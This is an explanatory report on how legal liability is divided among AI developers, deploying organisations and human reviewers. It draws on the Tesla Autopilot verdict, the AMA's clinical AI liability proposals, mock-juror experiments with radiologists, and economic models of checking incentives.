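The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that the plaintiffs said the car should have had:

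- a restriction that would have stopped drivers from using Autopilot where the crash happened
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane

The plaintiffs also criticised the name "Autopilot". Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that many people have long considered the name misleading about what the system can do.

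Florida courts can judge a design by what ordinary consumers would expect or by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Under either test, they must use the technical knowledge available when the company made the car. The Chamber argues that these features were not customary in 2019 and that no car on sale then would have prevented the crash. McGee was steering and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The Chamber adds that braking for objects outside the lane could have made cars stop suddenly for no reason.

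Its argument about braking is reasonable, but its argument about the other two features is weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had sold Super Cruise, which worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver, so both features were feasible, even if few cars had them. It is less certain that they would have saved Benavides, since a driver without Autopilot can also drop a phone. But McGee might have been less willing to look away from the road without Autopilot.

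#### The ruling of February 2026 and the appeal

Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee deserved all the blame. She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was pending when the Chamber filed its brief on 9 July.

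The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, filed a second brief that day on the punitive damages alone. The foundation points out that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, while punitive damages in Florida require something close to criminal recklessness. It also relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in 2025. Marquette University Law School gives reasons why the jury might have seen recklessness, including Autopilot's history of crashes and suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data.

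The foundation also argues that $200 million exceeds Florida's limit, which is normally three times the compensatory damages. That limit would be about $128 million if the court multiplies only Tesla's 33% share of the victims' loss, and about $387 million if it multiplies the whole loss. If the court uses Tesla's share, the 33% could matter more on appeal than it did at trial.

The foundation argues that punitive damages are unavailable when someone else bears primary responsibility for the injury. If courts adopted that rule and applied it beyond cars to AI recommendations, a developer that convinced a court to assign the reviewer more than half the responsibility would reduce its own share and also avoid punitive damages, even if it had knowingly ignored a defect.

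### Why a reviewer differs from a driver

The 67% is a poor guide to the share a human in the loop would typically bear. McGee could see the road, and ordinary traffic law required him to watch it with or without Autopilot, whereas a duty officer may see only the recommendation. McGee also chose when to drive and when to reach for his phone, while the agency decides how many recommendations the officer has to approve.

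The case had no separate deployer, because McGee was using his own car. Some of his 67% may reflect choices that an employer would make in another setting, such as using a system on a type of road its developer had not designed it for. If McGee had been a delivery driver whose company required him to answer messages while driving, the jury might have divided the blame differently.

The closest equivalent to McGee at the flood agency would be an officer who had ample time and complete gauge readings but approved recommendations while watching a film. Even then, the verdict would not clear the developer, because the jury blamed Tesla for a third of the loss although the driver was obviously careless. A developer whose reviewers were merely overworked could bear a larger share, but a single verdict under appeal is weak evidence for predicting any percentage.

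### When one party cannot pay

A victim recovers little from a party that has no money, however large that party's share of the loss. Suppose the court assigns 72% of the flood loss to the developer and 28% to the agency, but the developer can pay only €1 million. If each party owes only its own share, the residents collect €2.9 million and do not recover the other €4.1 million.

Joint and several liability lets claimants collect the whole €7 million from either party. The agency pays what the developer cannot and is left with a claim against an insolvent company. This can seem unfair to an agency that was only 28% responsible, and in principle a party with a 1% share could pay nearly everything. For this reason, many American states have restricted or abolished the rule. English law generally keeps it, and the EU's revised product-liability rules apply it when several companies are liable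 for the same damage.

There is a strong case for keeping the rule for AI recommendations. Somebody has to bear the risk that a developer goes bankrupt, and the agency chose the developer without the residents' involvement. It could also have checked the developer's finances or demanded proof of insurance before signing. The rule would be much harder to defend if it were applied to the duty officer personally, but residents have little reason to sue an officer who could never pay €7 million when they can sue the employer.

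### Indemnity clauses, caps and insurance

The developer and the agency will also have signed a contract before the flood, which may divide the loss differently than the court does. An indemnity clause makes one of them pay the other's liabilities. A liability cap limits what one can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period. The table shows how such terms, or a developer's lack of money, could change who bears the €7 million.

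| Situation | Developer pays | Agency pays | Residents go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay the shares the court set | €5.1m | €1.9m | €0 |
| Developer has only €1m; each owes its own share | €1m | €1.9m | €4.1m |
| Developer has only €1m; joint and several liability | €1m | €6m | €0 |
| Residents collect from the agency, which can recover only €0.5m under a cap | €0.5m | €6.5m | €0 |
| Agency has agreed to indemnify the developer | €0 | €7m | €0 |

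With the indemnity, the developer pays nothing for a defect that accounts for 72% of the loss, so it has less reason to fix it. The agency would have done better to demand an indemnity from the developer, but that would be worth only as much as the developer could pay. Judges often require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own carelessness. An exclusion elsewhere in the contract can also defeat an indemnity claim, as Seqwater discovered after the Brisbane flood.

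Caps and indemnities bind only the parties that agreed to them. The residents never signed the contract, so they could sue the developer directly without being limited by the cap. Under the EU's revised product-liability rules, a company cannot limit by contract what it owes an injured person. It can still use a contract to recover the money from a business customer, so the victim is protected, but the incentive to prevent harm may fall on the party less able to prevent it.

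The victim may not know about contract terms that shift liability. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the parties in a medical AI case may blame one another and may already have reallocated liability by contract. Suppliers and customers usually keep these contracts confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how often what each party pays matches its share of the fault.

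Insurance shifts some of the loss from the developer to its insurer. Suppose the developer has a policy that covers €5 million after the developer has paid the first €100,000. Its €5.1 million share then costs it €100,000, plus any increase in its premiums. If the insurer sets premiums without looking at how well the software works, the judgment gives the developer little reason to improve it. An insurer that requires test results before offering cover could do more for safety than how the court divides the loss. If the policy excludes claims involving AI, the developer would have to pay its full share itself, and the residents would again depend on its ability to pay.

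The reviewer rarely pays in these cases. English law in theory allows an employer to reclaim the money from a careless employee, but employers and their insurers hardly ever do. A self-employed doctor is at greater financial risk and, even with malpractice insurance, may face higher premiums and a damaged reputation.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, published a framework for liability when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their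 control. The framework also criticises indemnification clauses in AI vendors' contracts, according to Bruce (2026) in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*.

*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) describes the AMA's view that accountability should go to whoever is best positioned to understand a tool's risks and prevent or reduce the harm, a principle that resembles Calabresi's. That will often be the developer if the software is flawed, and it will be the hospital if the workload is impossible.

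In November the AMA went further and called for new federal and state laws. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, sets out what it wants:

- protection from liability for doctors who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient
- a requirement that AI companies carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data
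- responsibility for hospitals, insurers and technology vendors when they require the use of a particular AI product and it causes harmful errors

The last demand builds on an earlier AMA position, reported by Nashville Medical News, that anyone who mandates the use of AI must take on all applicable liability. The shield is a bigger step, because a doctor with a complete shield would bear no liability. When the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected to the state medical boards' guidance for placing sole liability on the doctor, he called for "shared liability", according to Law360.

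Doctors would gain most from the shield, and in some cases they deserve it. In the AMA's example, an AI system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to verify the information it used. That doctor is in much the same position as a duty officer whose screen shows only the recommendation.

The words "as intended" are the problem. If a developer's instructions tell doctors to verify every output, a doctor who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended, and so loses the protection when they need it. But if the intended use is simply to follow the recommendation, the rule protects even a doctor who had plenty of time and never opened the patient's file. A better rule would depend on whether the doctor had a realistic chance of catching the error.

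Hospitals could escape the rule on required products by making a tool officially optional while setting quotas that nobody could meet without it. To prevent this, the law would need to take account of workload as well as formal mandates.

Compulsory insurance would help patients, because a successful claim against a small developer would be more likely to be paid. The shield could hurt them by removing the defendant whose carelessness they may find easiest to prove. Cohen points out that patients may struggle to learn how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design or to show that the product caused the harm. If the shield came into force without easier access to evidence, some patients who would have a good claim under today's law might recover nothing.

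Hospitals have their own reasons to want developers to share responsibility. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, told a conference in October that in most states healthcare providers are liable when an AI tool they use goes wrong. He described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI labs over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. According to Bettelheim, hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws inside them are hard for anyone else to identify. This would save hospitals money, and it makes sense for flaws that appear at every hospital. But a developer may not notice that a tool is failing on one hospital's patients, or that the hospital's doctors have stopped checking it.

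Device makers are resisting part of that burden. Their trade group, AdvaMed, wants the US Food and Drug Administration to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that ignore how risky a product is. Matching the monitoring to the risk is sensible, but developers would also benefit in court if nobody collected the data that could reveal a defect.

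At least one developer, Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has accepted some of the risk by obtaining malpractice insurance. Anderson said the state was considering shared liability. He thinks other technology companies may follow Doctronic, especially where AI works with little supervision. Developers have less incentive to do so when a doctor signs off on every recommendation, because they can still hope the doctor's insurer will pay.

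## How jurors blame a professional who disagrees with AI

Courts have decided few cases about doctors who used AI, and most malpractice claims settle before trial, so doctors and their insurers have little evidence of how a jury would treat a doctor who used it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. With few verdicts to study, researchers have turned to mock jurors, who read a short account of an invented lawsuit and say whether the doctor was at fault.

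### A brain bleed that the AI found

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, they recruited 1,334 American adults aged 18 to 89. They invented two lawsuits against a radiologist, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

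Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports that researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the facts. One did not mention AI. In the other four, an AI system had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants learned how often the system made mistakes.

In the brain-bleed case, about 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. That share rose by about 17 percentage points, to 72.9%, when the AI had flagged the bleed that the radiologist missed. It fell by only about six points, to 50.0%, when the AI had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be chance. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a similar pattern for the cancer case, where 78.7% sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI.

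Bernstein suspects that people think AI is "magic" and never wrong. The results from the versions with error rates give this some support. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, half of the participants who weren't given an error rate sided with the patient, compared with a third of those told the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its all-clears that are wrong. Information about errors also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI.

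But a fair juror who knows that AI makes mistakes would still be somewhat harsher on a radiologist who ignored an AI flag than on one who missed a bleed that the AI also missed. The flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again, and it suggests that the bleed was visible. If the AI missed the bleed too, it was probably hard to see.

How much more harshly jurors judge a radiologist for overruling an AI flag depends on how often the flags are false alarms. A radiologist who overrules a flag is usually right if 90 of every 100 are wrong, but if only five are wrong, overruling one without a further test looks reckless. Participants who did not know the false alarm rate had to guess it.

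A jury sees only the case in which a radiologist was wrong to overrule the AI, while radiologists who use such software see its false alarms every day. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 of these radiologists and found that only 18.5% agreed that false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and only two trusted the AI when it contradicted their first impression.

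### Reading the scan before the AI does

In March 2026 Bernstein's team published a follow-up in *Nature Health* with 282 new participants. The patient was a 50-year-old who had come to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous for someone with a brain bleed, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

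Half the participants read that the radiologist interpreted the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The others read that the radiologist interpreted it twice, first without the AI's result and then with it. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist interpreted the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist interpreted it twice.

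The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleed both times and dismissed a correct flag. Since the result for the patient was the same, participants apparently gave credit for the effort or for forming an independent opinion. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the double reader both looked an extra time and looked before seeing the AI's result. A third group, in which the radiologist looked twice after seeing the flag, would have helped to separate them. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

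### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) was the first experiment of this kind. It tested a common prediction that the law would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and described to them a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses.

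The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The patient was harmed in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. Higher scores meant less blame.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Americans and Germans in 2023 and 2024. They included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

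| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The fairest comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose. In 2020, Americans rated either dose 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended it. By 2023, the difference was 0.42 points. The two studies excluded participants in different ways, so attitudes may not have changed that much, but the lower figure is a reason not to treat the size of the effect as fixed. Among German adults, the difference for the unusual dose was only 0.07 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

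A doctor who rejected unusual AI advice and gave standard care was rated no more reasonable overall than one who followed the advice, so neither study supports the prediction that rejecting such advice is the safe choice. German doctors were generally more lenient than the other groups, and they rated accepting unusual advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But they all worked at academic hospitals and may not judge cases as experienced court experts would.

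Together with the radiology results, these experiments give a cautious doctor a reason to agree with the AI, because a doctor can blame the system after following bad advice but has to explain a decision to reject good advice. This incentive is counterproductive if the hospital wants doctors to catch the system's mistakes before signing off.

### Why the blame moves to a person

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people blame doctors for AI errors because doctors appear to control how they use the technology. They cited research in which people consistently saw doctors as more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organisations or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). The public also tends to credit doctors with extraordinary abilities, which Patil calls "superhumanization", and then expects them to know when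 an opaque system is wrong.

Much of that control is illusory, as the American Medical Association also argues. In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil adds that doctors get little help learning when to trust the systems their hospitals buy. The article presents an argument, not experimental results, and Patil says its prediction that this pressure will cause more mistakes extrapolates from research on other workers. But its account of perceived control closely fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone.

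People can blame the hospital as well as the doctor. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to say they would sue, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was. In a second study comparing ways of working with the AI, people blamed the hospital less when the doctor combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. This gives hospitals a reason to involve doctors more closely.

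*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, on what happens to blame that people want to place on the AI itself. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases, such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business data, among the victim, the company deploying the AI system, the person using it and the system. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and had to divide the blame again without it.

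Suppose a participant first assigns 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer should answer for its system, its share ought to rise to 55% when the AI's share is reassigned. But in 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share went to the user or victim.

That figure overstates the hostility to users and victims. Many participants may just have scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, which in this example gives 12%, 47% and 41%. Against that baseline, only 27% of judgments shifted extra blame to the user or victim. One participant who started with the shares above ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user, so removing the AI lowered the deployer's share. The users in these cases had given the AI its instructions, so they resemble someone operating a tool more than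 a duty officer approving recommendations from a system the agency chose.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed participants how their percentages of fault would translate into money under different legal rules. Participants rarely moved a share across a threshold that changed who could collect. They did so in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. The researchers conclude that lawmakers could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users without jurors inventing fault to make a rich company pay. The evidence is encouraging, though many participants had started too far from a threshold to be tempted to cross it.

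More blame does not always lead to more punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants held people who behaved selfishly more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a human's, but did not punish them more. This may not apply to malpractice, because carelessness is a different wrong from selfishness.

### When the overseer feels less responsible

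People who oversee AI may judge themselves differently than jurors do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had disabled the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one.

Participants with one option made better decisions, because the simulated AI always kept the right action available in the first nine emergencies. But they felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six. The number of options did not significantly affect how responsible participants thought the developer was.

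Participants with several options felt responsible for the crash in the tenth emergency, even though every action led to a crash. Faas and colleagues infer that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but this suggests that the appearance of a choice may be enough. They do warn against giving overseers "pseudo-choices", which would include a second button that changes nothing.

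Much like the one-option group, the duty officer at the flood agency can only approve or reject a single recommendation. The officer may feel that the system made the decision, while a jury sees a person who could have refused. The drone study used volunteers and no real drone, so it is weak evidence of how strongly a professional would feel this way.

### How a jury could change the decision to test

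Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering needless scans. The incentive can be worked out for a radiologist who thinks a scan is clear and cares only about legal risk. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease anyway, *q* the chance of losing a lawsuit if the radiologist misses it, *D* the damages the radiologist would bear and *C* the radiologist's own cost of ordering another test. Skipping the test carries an expected loss of *p* × *q* × *D*, so the radiologist orders it when:

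*p* > *C* / (*q* × *D*)

Suppose ordering a test takes $50 worth of time and losing would cost the radiologist $100,000. If *q* is 50.0%, as when the AI also missed the bleed, the radiologist tests anyone whose chance of disease exceeds 0.1%. If *q* is 72.9%, as when the AI flagged it, the threshold falls by 31%, to 0.069%. The percentage drop would be the same for any values of *C* and *D*, provided the flag did not change them. The threshold with a flag is also about 23% lower than for a radiologist working without AI.

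A flag is also evidence of disease, and testing for that reason is good medicine. The lower threshold adds patients whose chance of disease, even with the flag, is between one in 1,460 and one in 1,000. If each scan costs $1,000, finding one bleed among them costs between $1 million and $1.5 million. Some of those tests might be worthwhile, because a missed bleed can be catastrophic. But the radiologist's calculation leaves out the cost of the scans and the patient's anxiety. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, makes this point in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

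The weakest step is using the share of mock jurors who favour the patient as the chance of losing. Real jurors deliberate, and a majority can win over the rest. If 12 people are drawn at random from a population in which 50.0% favour the patient, there is a 39% chance that at least seven of them do. If 72.9% of the population favour the patient, that chance is 92%. If the initial majority always prevailed, the testing threshold would fall by 58% rather than 31%.

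Other features of a trial could shrink the effect. The mock jurors read a brief summary, without a judge's explanation of the law or testimony from opposing experts. At a trial, the radiologist's expert could tell the jury how often the AI raises false alarms, and that kind of information made participants more lenient. Many patients with a good claim also never sue, but this changes the 31% only if a flag in the records makes a lawsuit more likely, which it may well do.

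The radiology experiments also tested only lawsuits over missed disease, not lawsuits against radiologists who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a risky procedure. If jurors punished that mistake too, *C* would include the risk of a second kind of lawsuit, and ordering more tests would do less to protect doctors from being sued.

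## Whether liability makes people check more or only protect themselves

Fear of a lawsuit could make a radiologist look harder at a scan, as defenders of negligence law expect. It could also lead her to order an extra scan that may do nothing for the patient, which is the reaction doctors describe when they complain about the law. Making reviewers liable for their approvals achieves little if they respond only by writing longer notes.

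### Telling the two effects apart

If liability improves checking, reviewers would catch more errors and cause less harm. If it only makes them defensive, they would order more tests, issue more warnings, write more notes or avoid risky work, without any drop in errors. Tests and notes may increase in both cases, so counting them doesn't show which effect liability has had.

Counting the errors caught can also mislead, because a flood officer who warned every section every night would never miss a flood. Suppose the officer receives 24,000 recommendations not to warn in a year, 24 of them wrong, and the agency then threatens to punish officers for missed floods.

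| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | 2 of 24 | 240 |
| After, if checking improves | 14 of 24 | 240 |
| After, if the officer only becomes more cautious | 5 of 24 | 2,640 |

The cautious officer catches three more errors but issues 2,400 more needless warnings, and is no better at telling a good recommendation from a bad one. Someone who looked only at missed floods would consider this an improvement.

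### Why negligence law should produce careful reviews

In the standard economic account, negligence law works by making carelessness more expensive than care. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, each uncaught error causes €20,000 of harm on average, and a reviewer's time costs €1 a minute.

| Time per recommendation | Cost of time | Errors caught | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
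| 20 seconds | €0.33 | 10% | €18 | €18.33 |
| 4 minutes | €4 | 60% | €8 | €12 |
| 10 minutes | €10 | 70% | €6 | €16 |

A four-minute review is best for everyone taken together, and if courts treat four minutes as the standard of care, it is also best for the reviewer. A reviewer who takes 20 seconds saves €3.67 of time but faces expected damages of €18, or €10 if the court counts only the errors that a careful review would have caught. Taking ten minutes uses an extra €6 of time and provides no further legal protection.

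This no longer holds when the standard is unclear. If a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will demand ten minutes, a four-minute review has a total expected cost of €10.40, so taking the full ten is cheaper for the reviewer. The extra six minutes cost €6 but prevent only €2 of harm. Uncertainty can also encourage haste. If the reviewer sees only a 10% chance that a court will condemn a 20-second approval, hurrying costs €2.13, about half the cost of a proper review.

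Courts also can't observe how carefully a reviewer checked. They see timestamps and notes. If writing "gauges checked", which takes 30 seconds, persuades a judge as well as four minutes of checking would, the reviewer can get the same legal protection for less than €1 of working time.

The third failure is that a reviewer may have too little to lose. A reviewer with only €3,000 faces expected damages of €2.70 for a hurried approval, which is less than the cost of checking. Insurance weakens the incentive to check in much the same way. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, note that American doctors' malpractice premiums depend on their specialty and area, not their own record, and that claims seldom exceed the doctors' cover.

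Doctors still have reasons to fear a lawsuit, including the time it takes and the damage to their reputation. Any malpractice payment made on their behalf goes into a national database that hospitals can search. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reports that 31% of American physicians have faced a malpractice suit, though more than 70% of suits end without a payment. For most doctors, then, the threat is the lawsuit itself more than the payment, so a law that only limits payments may change their behaviour less than its supporters expect.

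### A model of a developer and a user who can check

In the simple account, only one person takes care. With AI, the developer can make the system more accurate and the user can check its output, and a liability rule that encourages one may discourage the other. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, a working paper in the University of Barcelona's economics series.

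In their model, a user chooses between a safe option that pays nothing and a risky one that pays *V*. With probability *q* conditions are bad, and the risky option then does harm *H* to other people. The user also suffers a loss *d*, mostly to reputation, that can't be transferred to anyone else. An AI system advises on whether conditions are good. With probability *p* the system is reliable and its advice is correct. Otherwise its advice is no better than a coin toss.

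The user can pay *k* to check the output. If the system is unreliable, the check exposes this with probability *m*, but it doesn't reveal the right answer. For example, an architect may notice that an AI-designed bridge is too low for ships to pass under but not know what the right design is.

One of the paper's own examples sets *V* = 4, *H* = 20, *d* = 4, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2. Without any advice, the risky option has an expected loss of *L* = *q*(*H* + *d*) − *V* = 3.2, so a user who has to pay for the harm avoids it. Suppose the system now recommends it. An unreliable system does so half the time, and a check then saves 3.2 if it exposes the problem. Averaged over all cases, checking is therefore worth:

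*m* × (1 − *p*)/2 × *L*

At 65% reliability, the benefit is 0.45 and checking every favourable recommendation costs 0.13 on average, so the user checks. At 95% reliability, the benefit falls to 0.06 and the cost is 0.14, so the user stops checking. With these numbers, a liable user ignores the system below about 14% reliability, checks it between 14% and 89%, and trusts it above 89%.

If the developer pays for the harm instead, the user risks only the reputational loss. That averages 1.2 against a gain of 4, so the user accepts every favourable recommendation and never checks. But if the user is liable and the developer isn't, the developer invests nothing in accuracy, because De Chiara and colleagues assume that users can't observe this investment and so won't pay more for it.

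User liability can be the better rule only if it leads to checking that is worth its cost. In the example, it gives the better overall result when the system is between about 14% and 65% reliable. Above 65%, developer liability gives the better result, even though a liable user would still check a system that is up to 89% reliable. The best rule can therefore change as AI improves. For activities that would be worth the risk even without advice, developer liability is the better rule in the model at every level of accuracy.

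#### What reputation changes

A user with enough reputation at stake may check even when the developer pays. In the example, this is possible only if *d* exceeds about 13. But concern for reputation doesn't reliably produce the right amount of checking. It can lead users to check a system too poor to be worth using, or to avoid a useful one because they know they won't check it and fear the embarrassment. Greater concern for reputation can also make the system worse, because a developer that expects users to reject its product has no reason to improve it.

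De Chiara and colleagues also consider a kind of safe harbour, a rule under which the developer pays only if the user checked. This rule produces more checking than either of the others, and some of that checking is purely self-protective. A user who has little reputation to lose, and whose findings nobody else can see, may check, discover that the output is unreliable, and go ahead anyway, because having checked is enough to make the developer liable. Splitting the damages avoids this abrupt shift in liability, but raising the user's share encourages checking while discouraging the developer from investing in accuracy.

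The user in this model buys the system, decides how carefully to check it and can afford to pay for the harm. That describes the flood agency much better than its duty officer, who must also consider what managers do to people who fall behind. The model also assumes that users correctly infer how accurate the system is, which excludes automation bias. Its case against user liability depends on users being unable to observe that accuracy. If they could, they would pay more for a better system, and making them liable would produce both good checking and good software.

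### Patients who cannot sue

Medicine offers the best field evidence on how professionals respond to liability, because lawmakers have changed malpractice rules many times. The US military allows an unusually clean comparison, because active-duty personnel treated by military doctors on a base can't sue for malpractice, but their family members treated at the same hospital can. Active-duty patients can also sue if they go to a civilian hospital under contract with the military.

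Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these differences to estimate the effect of removing the threat of a lawsuit. They compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in either place. This removes the effect of anything about base hospitals that affects both groups. They also studied base hospital closures, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the records covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013.

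Frakes and Gruber found that patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending, and 22% less diagnostic testing. They found no measurable harm to these patients in outcomes including deaths and readmissions. This is close to the self-protection prediction, since liability led to many more tests with no visible benefit.

Deaths and readmissions are crude measures, though, and a test can be useful without changing either. Military doctors are also more likely than others to be salaried, so they have less to gain financially from ordering tests, and service members are healthier than most patients.

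Weaker forms of protection don't have the same effect on testing. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 pieces of evidence on American malpractice reforms, most of them about caps on damages for pain and suffering. They found no clear change in diagnostic testing after caps, and one study found a rise in imaging spending. The difference may be that doctors can still be sued under a cap, while military immunity removes the lawsuit altogether. The review also found that caps tended to reduce treatments outside testing and childbirth without clearly worsening patients' health, another sign that some care had been defensive. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in malpractice reform, supported the review with a grant.

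### Does liability make care safer?

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) covers 37 studies of whether care is better where the risk of being sued is greater. Some studies measured more than one outcome.

| Outcome | No association found | Some or limited evidence of one |
|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 15 | 5 |
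| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as safety incidents and patient satisfaction | 7 | 5 |

The reviewers concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care. This doesn't prove that liability has no effect, because many of these studies could have missed a modest one. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, argued that the review may have been biased towards finding no effect because it grouped subtle changes in state law with measures such as claims and premiums. The editorial also pointed out that doctors tend to understand the law poorly, so they may not respond to a change because they haven't noticed it.

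The strongest contrary finding came two years later in Zabinski and Black's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022), which compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps on pain-and-suffering damages with hospitals elsewhere, before and after the change. Some preventable, non-fatal injuries to patients became more common in the states with caps, which suggests that liability had been making hospitals more careful. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, the same study found no effect on deaths after hospital admission. That combination is plausible because deaths are rarer than other injuries and often have causes no doctor could control, so a study that counted only deaths would have missed the decline in safety.

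#### Liability for one's own mistakes

Currie and MacLeod examined American births between 1989 and 2001, when 25 states changed their liability laws. They separated complications that care during delivery can sometimes prevent, such as excessive bleeding, from those it can't, such as a baby in the breech position. If liability affects that care, only the rate of preventable complications should change.

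In the study, caps on pain-and-suffering damages raised preventable complications by 6%. Limits on joint and several liability, which typically made a defendant owe the full amount only if it bore at least half the blame, lowered them by 13%. Neither reform affected complications that doctors can't prevent. The babies' scores on a standard health check at birth didn't change either, so the benefit went mainly to mothers or was too small for that test to detect.

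Currie and MacLeod explain the 13% by arguing that joint and several liability blurs responsibility, since a hospital may pay for a doctor's mistake and a doctor for a nurse's. After the reform, each party's legal risk depended more on its own conduct. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted six results, including Currie and MacLeod's, in which such reforms improved obstetric care, three that showed no effect and none that showed harm.

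This result complicates the case for joint and several liability for AI recommendations. The rule protects flooded residents if the developer goes bankrupt, but it may weaken each party's reason to be careful. This effect should be smaller if whoever pays the residents can reliably recover the other party's share, as the agency could from a solvent developer whose contract didn't cap its liability.

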